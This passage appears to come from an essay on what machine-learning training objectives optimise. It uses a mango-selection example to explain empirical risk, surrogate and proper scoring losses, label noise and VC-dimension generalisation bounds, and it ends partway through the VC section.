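# What training objectives in machine learning optimise, and what this implies for generalisation and objectivity

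## The parts of a learning problem

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of having a person write it. Engineers build spam filters, image classifiers and chatbots in much the same way. They choose a family of candidate rules with adjustable numbers, choose a formula for how badly a rule does on the examples, and run an algorithm that changes the numbers until the formula gives a low value. That formula is the training objective. "Objective" here means a function that somebody wants to minimise. Philosophers call a finding objective, roughly, when it does not depend on who made it, and it is far from obvious that this procedure produces objectivity in that sense.

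The mathematics of this procedure is called statistical learning theory. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), it began in Russia in the 1960s and became popular in the 1990s with the support vector machine, a method for recognising patterns. Researchers developed the theory both to build better algorithms and to answer the philosophical question of what justifies drawing conclusions from data.

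### A shopper and some mangoes

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a shopper at the market in Groningen who wants to pick out good mangoes without biting into them. She can judge their colour, on a scale from 0 for dark green to 1 for dark brown, and their softness, from 0 for rock hard to 1 for mushy. She has already eaten, say, twenty mangoes and noted whether each was good.

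The two numbers make up the input, written x, and the verdict is the label, y. The twenty pairs are the training sample. She wants a model, which is a function f that takes any colour and softness and returns a verdict, including for combinations she has never tasted. Every mango is a point in a square with colour along one axis and softness along the other, and a model marks part of that square as good.

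The model class is the set of functions the algorithm can choose from. She might allow only straight lines across the square, with everything on one side counting as good. Allowing curved boundaries as well would make the class larger. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, the class contains a function for every setting of the network's weights, which are its internal numbers. Someone has to choose the class beforehand, because infinitely many regions of the square fit all twenty verdicts but differ on whether they include the twenty-first mango. A restriction on which functions are allowed, or a preference among them, is called an inductive bias. A class's capacity is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels.

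Much bigger problems have the same parts. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, holds 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs or trucks. The input is the list of colour values of a picture's pixels, and the label is the kind of thing it shows.

### The market behind the sample

The twenty mangoes the shopper has eaten matter only for predicting whether other mangoes are good. Learning theorists therefore assume a probability distribution, D, over pairs of input and label. D determines how often a mango of a given colour and softness turns up at the stalls, and how often such a mango is good. Colour and softness need not determine whether a mango is good, since two mangoes can look and feel alike but taste different. The shopper does not know D. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that anyone who knew D could write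 down the best classifier using a formula, which would make learning trivial.

Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the theory, divides the problem slightly differently in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*. He distinguishes a generator that produces inputs, a supervisor that returns an output for each input, and a learning machine that can implement some set of functions. The task is to choose the function that best approximates the supervisor's responses. In the mango example, the generator is whatever brings mangoes to the stalls, and the supervisor is the shopper's palate on the days she ate them. The model therefore has to match her verdicts, and the formalism leaves open whether those verdicts are any good.

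The assumption that connects the sample to future cases is that the training cases and the new cases are all independent draws from the same distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). This assumption is substantial. Sterkenburg and colleagues class it as a "uniformity of nature" assumption, after the old philosophical idea that what we have not observed will resemble what we have. *Learning without Concentration for General Loss Functions* (2014) describes the underlying idea more bluntly as "sampling mimics reality".

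The assumption sometimes holds. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf think it is safe for handwritten digits collected from many different people, but badly wrong in drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so expensive that chemists label only a few compounds, which they choose by hand. The shopper would break the assumption by eating only the mangoes that the stallholder recommended, or by taking all twenty from one crate. It would also fail if the stalls switched to another variety next month, because the standard theory assumes that D stays fixed over time. However, the theory needs no assumption about what D looks like, whereas traditional statistics usually does.

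### Two risks

A loss is a number that expresses how bad one prediction is, given the recorded outcome. The simplest one for verdicts is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it treats both kinds of mistake alike. A shopper who minds a wasted euro more than a missed treat could assign a higher loss to buying a bad mango than to passing over a good one, but she cannot learn from the twenty mangoes whether she should. Where the outcome is a quantity, such as a price, the squared difference between prediction and outcome is a common choice.

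The true risk of a model is its expected loss on new cases from D:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the loss and the E stands for an average over everything D could produce, weighted by how likely it is. With the zero-one loss, R(f) is the probability that the model misjudges the next mango. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n cases in the training sample S:

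$$\hat{R}_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If a line across the square misclassifies two of the twenty mangoes, its empirical risk is 0.1. We can calculate this from the sample, but we can't calculate R(f) because D is unknown.

Because the true risk is unknown, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) instead picks a model with the lowest empirical risk in the model class. Vapnik presents ERM as a principle of induction, based on the assumption that the function with the lowest empirical risk will also have a true risk close to the lowest in the class. Least squares and maximum likelihood, two classical statistical methods, are instances of ERM.

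The assumption can fail badly. Suppose a model classifies a mango as good only if its colour and softness exactly match those of a mango the shopper has eaten and liked. Its empirical risk is zero, provided no two of her mangoes had the same colour and softness but tasted different. But it rejects almost every other mango in the market, so if half of the market's mangoes are good, its true risk is 0.5. The difference between true and empirical risk is the generalisation gap, which here is also 0.5.

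### From the sample to a trained model

An optimiser, usually some form of gradient descent, searches for a low point of the training objective. Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times, typically using one random example or a small batch at each step.

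This does not work on the zero-one loss. Shifting a line across the square slightly usually changes no classifications, so the loss stays the same and doesn't indicate which way to move the line. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that minimising the zero-one loss directly is NP-hard even for linear rules, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Engineers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a formula with a usable slope, and hope that reducing it will also reduce the number of mistakes.

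The hinge loss is one of these. The model gives each mango a score, s, which is positive if it classifies the mango as good and negative if it classifies it as bad. The loss is max(0, 1 − y·s), where y is the correct label, +1 for good and −1 for bad. It is zero only when the score has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Suppose the score is a constant plus a weight times colour plus a weight times softness, and the constant and both weights start at zero. A good mango with colour 0.6 and softness 0.5 then has a loss of 1. One gradient step of size 0.1 changes the constant to 0.1 and the weights to 0.06 and 0.05, which raises the score to about 0.16 and reduces the loss to about 0.84. The same step may increase the loss on another mango, which is why training needs many steps.

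Engineers often add a penalty on large weights, meant to help the model generalise. The training objective in the mango problem could then be

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\,1-y_i\,s(x_i)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where w collects the weights and λ sets how much the penalty counts. This has drifted some way from the true risk. Twenty mangoes stand in for a market, and a sloped formula with a penalty stands in for a count of mistakes.

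To learn how the trained model does on new cases, engineers keep some labelled cases, called the test set, out of training and compute the average loss on them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The test score estimates the true risk under conditions that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be i.i.d. draws from the distribution in question, and there must be enough of them. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the average over 1,000 test cases within about 0.043 of the true risk, with a probability of at least 95 percent. With 10,000 cases, the margin is about 0.014.

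The test score can use a different measure from the training loss. For example, the shopper can train on the hinge loss and then count mistakes. In practice, it is harder to keep the test data independent of the model, because researchers reuse the same public test sets for years. Hardt reports that critics worry this leads researchers to fit their models to quirks of the benchmark.

### Text and rewards

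Pretraining, the first stage of training for the language models behind chatbots, also lowers an average loss on a sample. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next (the cross-entropy loss). A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Pretraining approximately minimises the average loss over an enormous body of text, as *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets out. A model with no restrictions would reach the minimum by copying the frequencies with which each token follows each string in that text. For a long string that occurs only once, it would simply store the token that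 came next, like the lookup table in the mango example.

*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) compares next-token prediction to classification, with one target token for each context. It also notes that training with a margin loss, such as the hinge loss, stops widening the right answer's lead once it is large enough, whereas training with cross-entropy keeps widening the gap in likelihood between the leading candidate and the runner-up.

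Some parts of the learning problem change for language models. Nobody has to label the text, because each next token serves as the label. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on uses in physics, calls the method self-supervised for this reason and puts the usual amount of training text at 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens. The examples are also not independent, because the training objective takes many overlapping pieces from the same sequence, as *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account, describes. The largest change comes after training, when the model writes text and has to continue from its own earlier output. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites studies in which small errors at each step accumulate until the whole text is incoherent, but its own theorems show that minimising next-token loss can yield models whose output a test with limited computing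 power cannot distinguish from real text.

Reinforcement learning, which developers often apply to a language model after pretraining, raises a number where the other methods lower one. The number is the expected reward,

$$J(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim f}\big[r(\tau)\big]$$

where τ is a stretch of behaviour that the model itself produces (a full answer, or a game from start to finish) and r is the score it receives. The algorithm runs the model, scores what comes out, averages over the runs, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable.

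In supervised learning, every input comes with a recorded answer. This setting differs from that more than learning from text does, because the model receives only a score for what it did, with no record of what it should have done. The model's behaviour also affects which cases it sees, so the data distribution changes during training. A shopper who learned this way would find out only about the mangoes she bought, and if she gave up on green ones early, she might never discover that some of them are excellent.

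### Four things that people run together

What a model "learned to do" can mean any of four things. One is the intended target, which is what the designers want. For the shopper, that might be mangoes her dinner guests will enjoy. Another is the true risk, which is the model's expected error in predicting her own recorded verdicts on fruit from this market. A model with the lowest possible true risk could still disappoint guests who like their mangoes firmer than she does. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Schlangen, describe a similar gap in benchmarks between a task as people understand it, such as translation, and the dataset that stands for it, such as a particular set of English texts with German versions.

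The training objective is the hinge formula with its penalty, computed on twenty mangoes. It is the only one of the four that the optimiser works on. Training returns a function, which here is one particular line fixed by three numbers. This line may not minimise the training objective, because gradient descent has to stop somewhere, and other lines may score just as well. The line also doesn't contain the training objective in any obvious sense. The hinge formula appears nowhere in the three numbers, and the shopper doesn't minimise anything when she compares a mango with her line at the stall.

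We can ask whether that line will correctly classify mangoes that nobody has tasted yet. We can also ask whether it marks a real division among mangoes, or whether its position comes from the shopper's taste and her decision to look at colour and softness and to draw only straight lines. This second question is whether the result of training is objective, in the philosophers' sense of the word.

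## What minimising a loss estimates when the data are noisy

Mangoes that look and feel alike can taste different, so no function of colour and softness predicts every mango's taste correctly. Noise is the variation in the recorded outcome that the inputs do not determine. The amount of noise depends on which inputs are used, and there might be less of it if the shopper also smelled the fruit.

A model gives one answer for each combination of colour and softness, even though outcomes vary within each combination, and the best answer depends on the loss. Suppose the sample is so large that empirical and true risk agree, and the model class contains every function. The model's answer for one input then doesn't restrict its answer for another, so minimising the true risk means minimising the expected loss at each input separately. A function that does this is called a Bayes-optimal predictor,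 and its true risk is the Bayes risk, which is usually above zero when the data are noisy.

### Mean, median and most frequent value

Suppose the shopper wants to predict the price of a crate. Out of every five crates with a given colour and softness, two sell for 10 euros and the other three for 20, 30 and 80. The model's prediction for these crates is c.

With squared loss, the expected loss splits into two parts:

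$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\big(\mathbb{E}[Y]-c\big)^2$$

The variance, here 680, does not depend on c. The other part is zero when c equals the mean, so the best prediction is 30.

With absolute loss, raising c by a euro adds a euro of loss for every crate that costs less than c and removes a euro for every crate that costs more. At c = 15, two crates cost less and three cost more, so raising c reduces the total loss. At c = 25, three cost less and two cost more, so lowering c reduces it. The best prediction is the median, 20.

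Zero-one loss penalises every wrong prediction equally, so the best prediction is the most frequent value, 10, even though it is wrong for three crates in five.

| Prediction | Average squared loss | Average absolute loss | Average zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1080 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 780 | 18 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 680 | 20 | 0.8 |

If the most expensive crate cost 800 euros instead of 80, the mean would jump to 174, while the median and the most frequent value would not change. The three summarise the prices in different ways, and none is the single correct prediction for these crates. Whoever chooses the loss decides which one the model is trained to estimate.

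Other losses estimate other features of the distribution. If a loss penalises each euro of underestimation nine times as much as each euro of overestimation, the best prediction is the 90th percentile. Different losses can also estimate the same feature. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the mean is the minimiser for a whole family of losses, the Bregman functions. Some features have no matching loss. One is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance of how bad the worst few percent of cases are on average.

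Gneiting also shows that an informed forecast can score worse than an uninformed one when the loss does not match the quantity being predicted. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. One knew the process generating the values and always predicted the true conditional mean. The other two ignored the data, one predicting 5 every day and the other 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07, compared with 22.73 for the constant forecast of 5 and 7.61 for the constant forecast of 0.05. But the forecaster who always predicted 0.05 had a slightly lower absolute error than the informed one, 0.96 compared with 0.97, and the one who always predicted 5 had the lowest relative error, which divides the miss by the prediction.

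The values were so skewed that each day's median was less than half the mean. The informed forecaster predicted the mean, but the median minimises expected absolute error. A forecaster with the same knowledge who predicted the median reduced the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should either disclose the score beforehand or name the feature of the distribution they want.

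### Log loss and conditional probabilities

A model can also return a probability for every possible outcome. Suppose a mango of some colour and softness is good with probability p, and the model predicts q. Its expected log loss is

$$L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this is −p/q + (1−p)/(1−q), which is zero only at q = p. The same holds for any number of outcomes, so the best prediction for the crates is a probability of 0.4 for 10 euros and 0.2 for each other price. The shopper can then work out the mean, the median or the most frequent value from these probabilities.

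The expected log loss splits into a part that no model can change and a part that measures the model's error:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y)=\underbrace{-\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}}_{\text{Kullback-Leibler divergence}}$$

The left-hand side is the cross-entropy. The divergence is never negative, because ln z is never larger than z − 1, and it is zero only when q and p are equal.

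Suppose a mango is good with probability 0.7 and the model predicts 0.9. The entropy is 0.611 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and the cross-entropy is 0.765, an excess of 0.154. A prediction of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.693, so here the overconfident prediction is worse than treating both outcomes as equally likely.

A perfect model would still have a loss of 0.611, so a loss above zero can be the best possible. We can't tell whether it is from the number alone. A model that predicts 0.54 for mangoes that are all good has almost the same loss, but it could reduce that loss to zero by predicting 1. Similarly, a language model's log loss on new text cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the context. Memorising the training sample, including its noise, lowers the training loss but not this minimum.

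### Proper scoring rules

Log loss belongs to a larger family. A loss for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule if no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. For two outcomes, *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) gives the condition as an inequality, which must hold for all p and q:

$$p\,\ell(p,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(p,0)\;\le\;p\,\ell(q,1)+(1-p)\,\ell(q,0)$$

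Here ℓ(q, 1) is the loss for predicting q when the outcome is 1. The rule is strictly proper if every q other than p has a strictly higher expected loss. A forecaster scored by such a rule minimises her expected loss by reporting the probability she believes.

Like the log score, the Brier score, (q − y)², is strictly proper (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Its expected value is also the sum of a floor, p(1−p), and an excess, (p−q)². In the example with 0.7 and 0.9, these are 0.21 and 0.04. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes the general pattern, in which each proper rule has its own entropy (the floor) and divergence (the excess).

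The absolute difference |q − y| is not a proper score for probabilities. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says so expects a loss of 0.42, but if she says 1, she expects a loss of only 0.3. As with the crates, the median minimises expected absolute loss, and the median of an outcome that is usually 1 is 1.

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules. Each corresponds to a convex function of the probabilities, by a theorem that McCarthy stated in 1956 and Hendrickson and Buehler later proved, according to *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules* (2013). All strictly proper rules agree on the best forecast when the model can output the true probability, but they can disagree when it can't. Suppose the true probability is 0.1 and a model can only output 0.001 or 0.3. Under the Brier score, 0.001 is better, with an expected excess loss of 0.010 against 0.040. Under log loss, 0.3 is better,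 with an expected excess loss of 0.116 against 0.367, because log loss heavily penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

### Training on a substitute for the zero-one loss

For a yes-or-no verdict, the Bayes-optimal predictor under zero-one loss predicts "good" when p is above 0.5, and it errs with probability min(p, 1−p). This loss gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so engineers train on a surrogate such as the hinge loss. Does the predictor that minimises the surrogate also make the fewest mistakes?

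Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, answered this for surrogates of the form φ(y·s), where y and s are the label and the score, as in the hinge loss. At an input with probability p, the expected surrogate loss is

$$p\,\varphi(s)+(1-p)\,\varphi(-s)$$

They call φ classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 0.5, forcing s to have the wrong sign (or to be zero) strictly increases the lowest achievable value of this expression. If φ is calibrated, any sequence of models whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum has an error rate that approaches the Bayes risk. If φ isn't calibrated, this fails for some distributions.

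A convex surrogate passes the test exactly when φ has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. The hinge loss, the logistic loss and the exponential loss used in AdaBoost all pass. A convex, decreasing loss can still fail. Bartlett and colleagues construct one that equals e^(−2m) when the margin m = y·s is at most zero and e^(−m) when it is positive, which leaves a kink at zero. With this loss, the best score is exactly zero for every p between one third and two thirds, so the trained model gives the shopper no usable prediction for the most uncertain mangoes.

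Calibration guarantees that the best score predicts the more likely class, but not that one can recover the class's probability from it. When the positive class has probability p = 0.7, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.4s for scores s between −1 and 1, so the best score is 1. The best score is also 1 at p = 0.99, so it doesn't distinguish the two probabilities. The expected exponential loss, however, is smallest when the score is half the log-odds, from which one can calculate p.

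Bartlett and colleagues also bound how far the error rate can exceed the Bayes risk when the surrogate risk is slightly above its minimum. If the hinge risk is 0.04 above its minimum, the error rate is at most 0.04 above the Bayes risk. For the same excess, the bound is 0.2 with the squared hinge loss and 0.28 with the exponential loss. These last two bounds grow roughly as the square root of the excess when it is small, and Zhong (2025) proves in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that this holds for all smooth surrogates in two-class problems.

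### When the model class leaves out the best classifier

The calibration results assume that the model class contains every function, or at least a classifier as good as the Bayes-optimal one. Model classes used in practice often don't, and then minimising even the hinge loss can select a classifier with a much higher error rate than the best one in the class.

Suppose 80 percent of mangoes have one brown spot and are good, and 20 percent have ten spots and are bad. The shopper can only score each mango as w × spots, with no constant. If w is positive, she accepts every mango and is wrong about 20 percent of them. If w is negative, she rejects every mango and is wrong about 80 percent. A positive w is therefore better, but the average hinge loss is lowest at w = −0.1, where it is 0.88, and is above 1 for every positive w. This happens because the ten-spot mangoes have scores ten times as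 large, so misjudging one adds far more to the hinge loss than misjudging a one-spot mango, while all mistakes add the same amount to the zero-one loss. A bigger sample would not help, since the example has no noise or sampling error.

In *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) work out when this can happen in classes restricted for outside reasons, such as fairness or ease of interpretation. If the restriction concerns only which inputs the classifier may accept, and the scores can take any size, hinge losses are the only surrogates that still lead to the best classifier in the class. In the spots example, the shopper could require the same verdict for all mangoes but let the two kinds have unrelated scores. If she gave one-spot mangoes a score of 1 and ten-spot mangoes a score of 0, which counts as acceptance, the average hinge loss would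 be 0.2, against 0.8 for rejecting everything, and she would get the right answer.

If the restriction also limits the form of the scores, as w × spots does, even minimising the hinge loss is not guaranteed to approach the best allowed rule. Kitagawa and colleagues give conditions under which it still does. One case is monotone classification, where raising an input may never turn a yes into a no. There, training with the hinge loss over bounded, non-decreasing scores approaches the best monotone rule.

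Zhong goes further and calls the older notion of consistency "not relevant" for a restricted class. He proposes instead a bound that takes the class into account and also applies to approximate minimisers, which are all that training on a finite sample can provide. He cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that suit the class but fail the older test did much better than a loss that passes it. Calibration is still a sensible minimum requirement for a surrogate when the class is very rich, but judging by the spots example, I would trust it much less for a small class.

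### Labels that are wrong

So far the records have been accurate and the mangoes have varied. The shopper may also write down the wrong verdict. Let p be the probability that a mango of some colour and softness is truly good. Suppose she records a good mango as bad with probability a, and a bad mango as good with probability b. A "good" in her notebook then comes either from a good mango she recorded correctly or from a bad one she didn't:

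$$p(1-a)+(1-p)\,b=(1-a-b)\,p+b$$

A model that minimises log loss, or any other strictly proper loss, learns this probability in place of p.

| True probability p | Learned, with a = b = 0.2 | Learned, with a = 0.4 and b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

When the two rates are equal and below one half, the learned probabilities move towards 0.5 but never cross it. The verdicts stay the same, although the model is less confident than it should be. When a = 0.4 and b = 0, the learned probability is 0.6p, which reaches 0.5 only at p = 0.83. The shopper now rejects mangoes that are good four times out of five. (The cut-off of 0.5 itself assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same.)

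As long as a + b is below 1, a higher p always gives a higher learned probability, so the mangoes keep their order from worst to best. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) applies this to gamma-ray astronomy, where one can learn the scoring function directly from noisy labels and the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) finds that one can optimise AUC, the chance that a random positive case outranks a random negative one, without knowing the flip rates.

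Someone who does know the rates can undo the damage by solving the formula for p. Another way is to change the loss. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives a corrected loss whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, a recorded "bad" keeps its ordinary loss, and a recorded "good" gets

$$\frac{\ell(\text{good})-0.4\,\ell(\text{bad})}{0.6}$$

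A truly good mango gets this value 60 percent of the time and ℓ(bad) the other 40 percent, so its average loss is ℓ(good). *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) instead weights each example according to the flip rates, which it estimates from the lowest label probabilities obtained from the noisy data.

### Equal flips and restricted classes

For the zero-one loss, flipping each label with the same probability η < 1/2 doesn't change which classifier has the lowest risk, even in a restricted class. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that a classifier with true risk R disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of η + (1−2η)R. With η = 0.2, classifiers with risks of 0.05 and 0.10 have disagreement rates of 0.23 and 0.26. The better classifier still has the lower rate, but the gap has shrunk from 0.05 to 0.03.

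Surrogate losses do not automatically have this protection. Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that, for many convex losses, there is a problem that a linear classifier can solve perfectly when trained on clean labels. If labels in both classes are flipped at the same nonzero rate, however small, the linear classifier trained on that problem does no better than random guessing. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) that this failure disappears if the model class contains every function, since minimising any calibrated loss then gives the right classifications. But a richer class needs more data, so they look for a loss that works with linear models.

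"Learning with Symmetric Label Noise: The Importance of Being Unhinged" removes the hinge from the hinge loss, leaving 1 − y·s, which can be negative. The losses for the two labels, 1 − s and 1 + s, add up to a constant, so flipping labels at an equal rate only rescales and shifts the expected loss, without changing its minimiser. The paper calls this the unhinged loss and proves that, apart from scaling and shifting, it is the only convex loss with a strong form of this robustness.

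But a minimiser that noise doesn't change may be a bad one even without noise. In the spots example, the average unhinged loss is 1 + 1.2w, so training makes w as negative as the class allows, and the shopper rejects every mango whether or not labels are flipped. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) proves more generally that minimising the unhinged loss can give an error rate of one half on noise-free data.

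### Noise that more data does not cure

With ordinary variation in the outcomes, more data improves the estimate of p but does not reduce the Bayes risk. More data also removes the effect of equal flips on the verdicts, but the amount needed rises with the flip rate, η. In the bound that Diochnos presents for a finite model class containing the true rule, the sufficient sample size grows in proportion to 1/(1−2η)². That is about 2.8 times the noise-free figure at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45.

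*Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) defines symmetric noise as label flips that spread evenly over all the wrong labels. With more than two classes, the correct label can remain the most frequent under this noise even when most labels are flipped. For example, with ten classes of picture and a flip rate of 0.6, a picture of a frog keeps the label "frog" 40 percent of the time, while each wrong label appears less than 7 percent of the time.

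If the rates are unequal, more data does not correct the resulting error. With a = 0.4 and b = 0, the cut-off moves to p = 0.83, and tasting a million mangoes instead of a thousand only estimates that value more precisely. To correct it, the shopper needs information about a and b, either from a second tasting or from an assumption about the market, such as that some mangoes are certain to be good.

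Estimating p is harder when the flip rate depends on the individual case, as when people mislabel blurry pictures more often than sharp ones. If 60 percent of the recorded labels at some input are "good", p could be 0.6 with perfect records, or 1 with 40 percent of good mangoes mislabelled, and the recorded data would be the same. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) combines a large noisy sample with a small audited one. The error due to the audited sample shrinks quickly as that sample grows, provided the flip rates depend only on the class. If they depend on the case, they can be estimated only from the audited sample, so its size limits the accuracy. All of this assumes that there is a true label, which is doubtful where annotators disagree about what the label means.

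Massart noise is a milder version in which the flip rate varies from case to case but is the same for both labels and always below one half. The correct label is then still the more likely one at each input, so if the class contains the true rule, that rule has the lowest expected error on the noisy labels. If the class doesn't contain it, the classifier with the lowest expected error on the noisy labels may not be the one that makes the fewest real errors. Suppose one classifier errs on 10 percent of mangoes, all of a kind whose labels flip 45 percent of the time, and another errs on 5 percent, whose labels never flip. Compared with a perfect classifier, the first disagrees with the recorded labels on only 1 percent more of the mangoes, and the second on 5 percent more. Given these two, empirical risk minimisation on a large sample will choose the first, although it makes twice as many real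 errors.

The worst case is an adversary who can tamper with whole examples. Suppose two rules agree on ordinary mangoes but disagree on a rare variety that makes up 5 percent of the market. The adversary controls one example in 21 and always shows the rare variety with the wrong label. On average, one of the 20 honest examples shows it with the right label, so the learner sees both labels equally often, whichever rule is true. Diochnos uses this argument, due to Kearns and Li, to show that no algorithm can guarantee an error below ε once the share of tampered examples reaches ε/(1+ε). For an error of 5 percent, that share is about 4.8 percent, regardless of the size of the dataset.

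## When low training error predicts low error on new data

A classifier can have a low empirical risk by luck, even when the labels are accurate. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each judge mangoes by flipping a fair coin, so each has a true risk of 0.5. A particular one has about one chance in 780 of getting at least 17 of the shopper's twenty mangoes right, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 72 percent. If the shopper picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes, its empirical risk will usually be 0.15 or less, but it can still be expected to misjudge half of any new mangoes.

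If she names a classifier before seeing the sample, its score on the sample is an unbiased estimate of its true risk. But the best score among many classifiers tends to be too optimistic, because picking the best makes it more likely that she picks one that did well by luck on these particular mangoes. The same happens with serious models, because their scores also reflect both quality and luck. Luck matters less in a bigger sample. On 1,000 mangoes, the best of the 1,000 coin-flippers is typically right only about 55 percent of the time.

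### A bound for finitely many models

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the margins for test scores earlier, limits the luck of one model. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and someone picks the model f before looking at the n examples, then

$$P\big(|\hat R_S(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To cover a class of M models, we need the chance that the sample misleads us about at least one of them. The union bound limits this: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events depend on each other. So

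$$P\big(\text{some } f \text{ in the class has } |\hat R_S(f)-R(f)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure we are willing to accept, and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 models, 1,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, 2M/δ is 40,000, its logarithm is about 10.6, and ε is about 0.073. The margin is 0.043 for a single model and 0.094 for a million. Adding models widens the margin slowly because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With twenty mangoes and 1,000 models, however, ε is 0.51, which is useless for a risk between 0 and 1.

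The bound holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. This justifies empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The true risk of the chosen model is at most ε above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is no higher than that of the best model in the class, because ERM picks the model with the lowest empirical risk. The best model's empirical risk is at most ε above its true risk. The chosen model's true risk is therefore at most 2ε above the best model's, or about 0.146 in the example.

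### From 1,000 models to all straight lines

Infinitely many straight lines cross the square of colour and softness, so M is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. But most of these lines label the sampled mangoes exactly as other lines do. If no three of the twenty mangoes lie on the same line, straight lines can label them in only 382 of the 1,048,576 possible ways.

The proof for infinite classes compares the sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so only the labels that classifiers assign to these 2n points matter. Straight lines can label 2,000 points in at most about four million ways. The bound depends on the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 15, so the infinite class behaves much like a large finite one, although the constants in the bound are worse.

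We want a class of models to have uniform convergence. This means that for every ε and δ, there is a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of every model in the class is within ε of its true risk. The same sample size must work for every distribution D. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, borrows the phrase "what you see is what you get" to describe this property.

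Whether a class has the property depends on how many points it can shatter. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them good or bad, it contains a function that gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines shatter three mangoes at the corners of a triangle, because for each of the eight labellings there is a line that produces it. They cannot shatter any set of four. If the four are the corners of a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the rest, no line separates it from the other three. The VC dimension of straight lines in the square is therefore 3.

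Once the sample is larger than the VC dimension d, the maximum number of labellings the model class can produce stops doubling with each new point and grows at most roughly as the d-th power of the sample size. Its logarithm then grows far more slowly than the sample size, so the bound on the gap between training error and error on new data shrinks towards zero.

The central result, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971, is that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is infinite, then for any n there are 2n points that the class shatters. Suppose a market sold only mangoes at those points. A sample of n mangoes would cover at most half of the points, and for every possible set of verdicts on the rest, the class would contain a rule that gives those verdicts and fits the sample perfectly.

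The required sample size grows in proportion to

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

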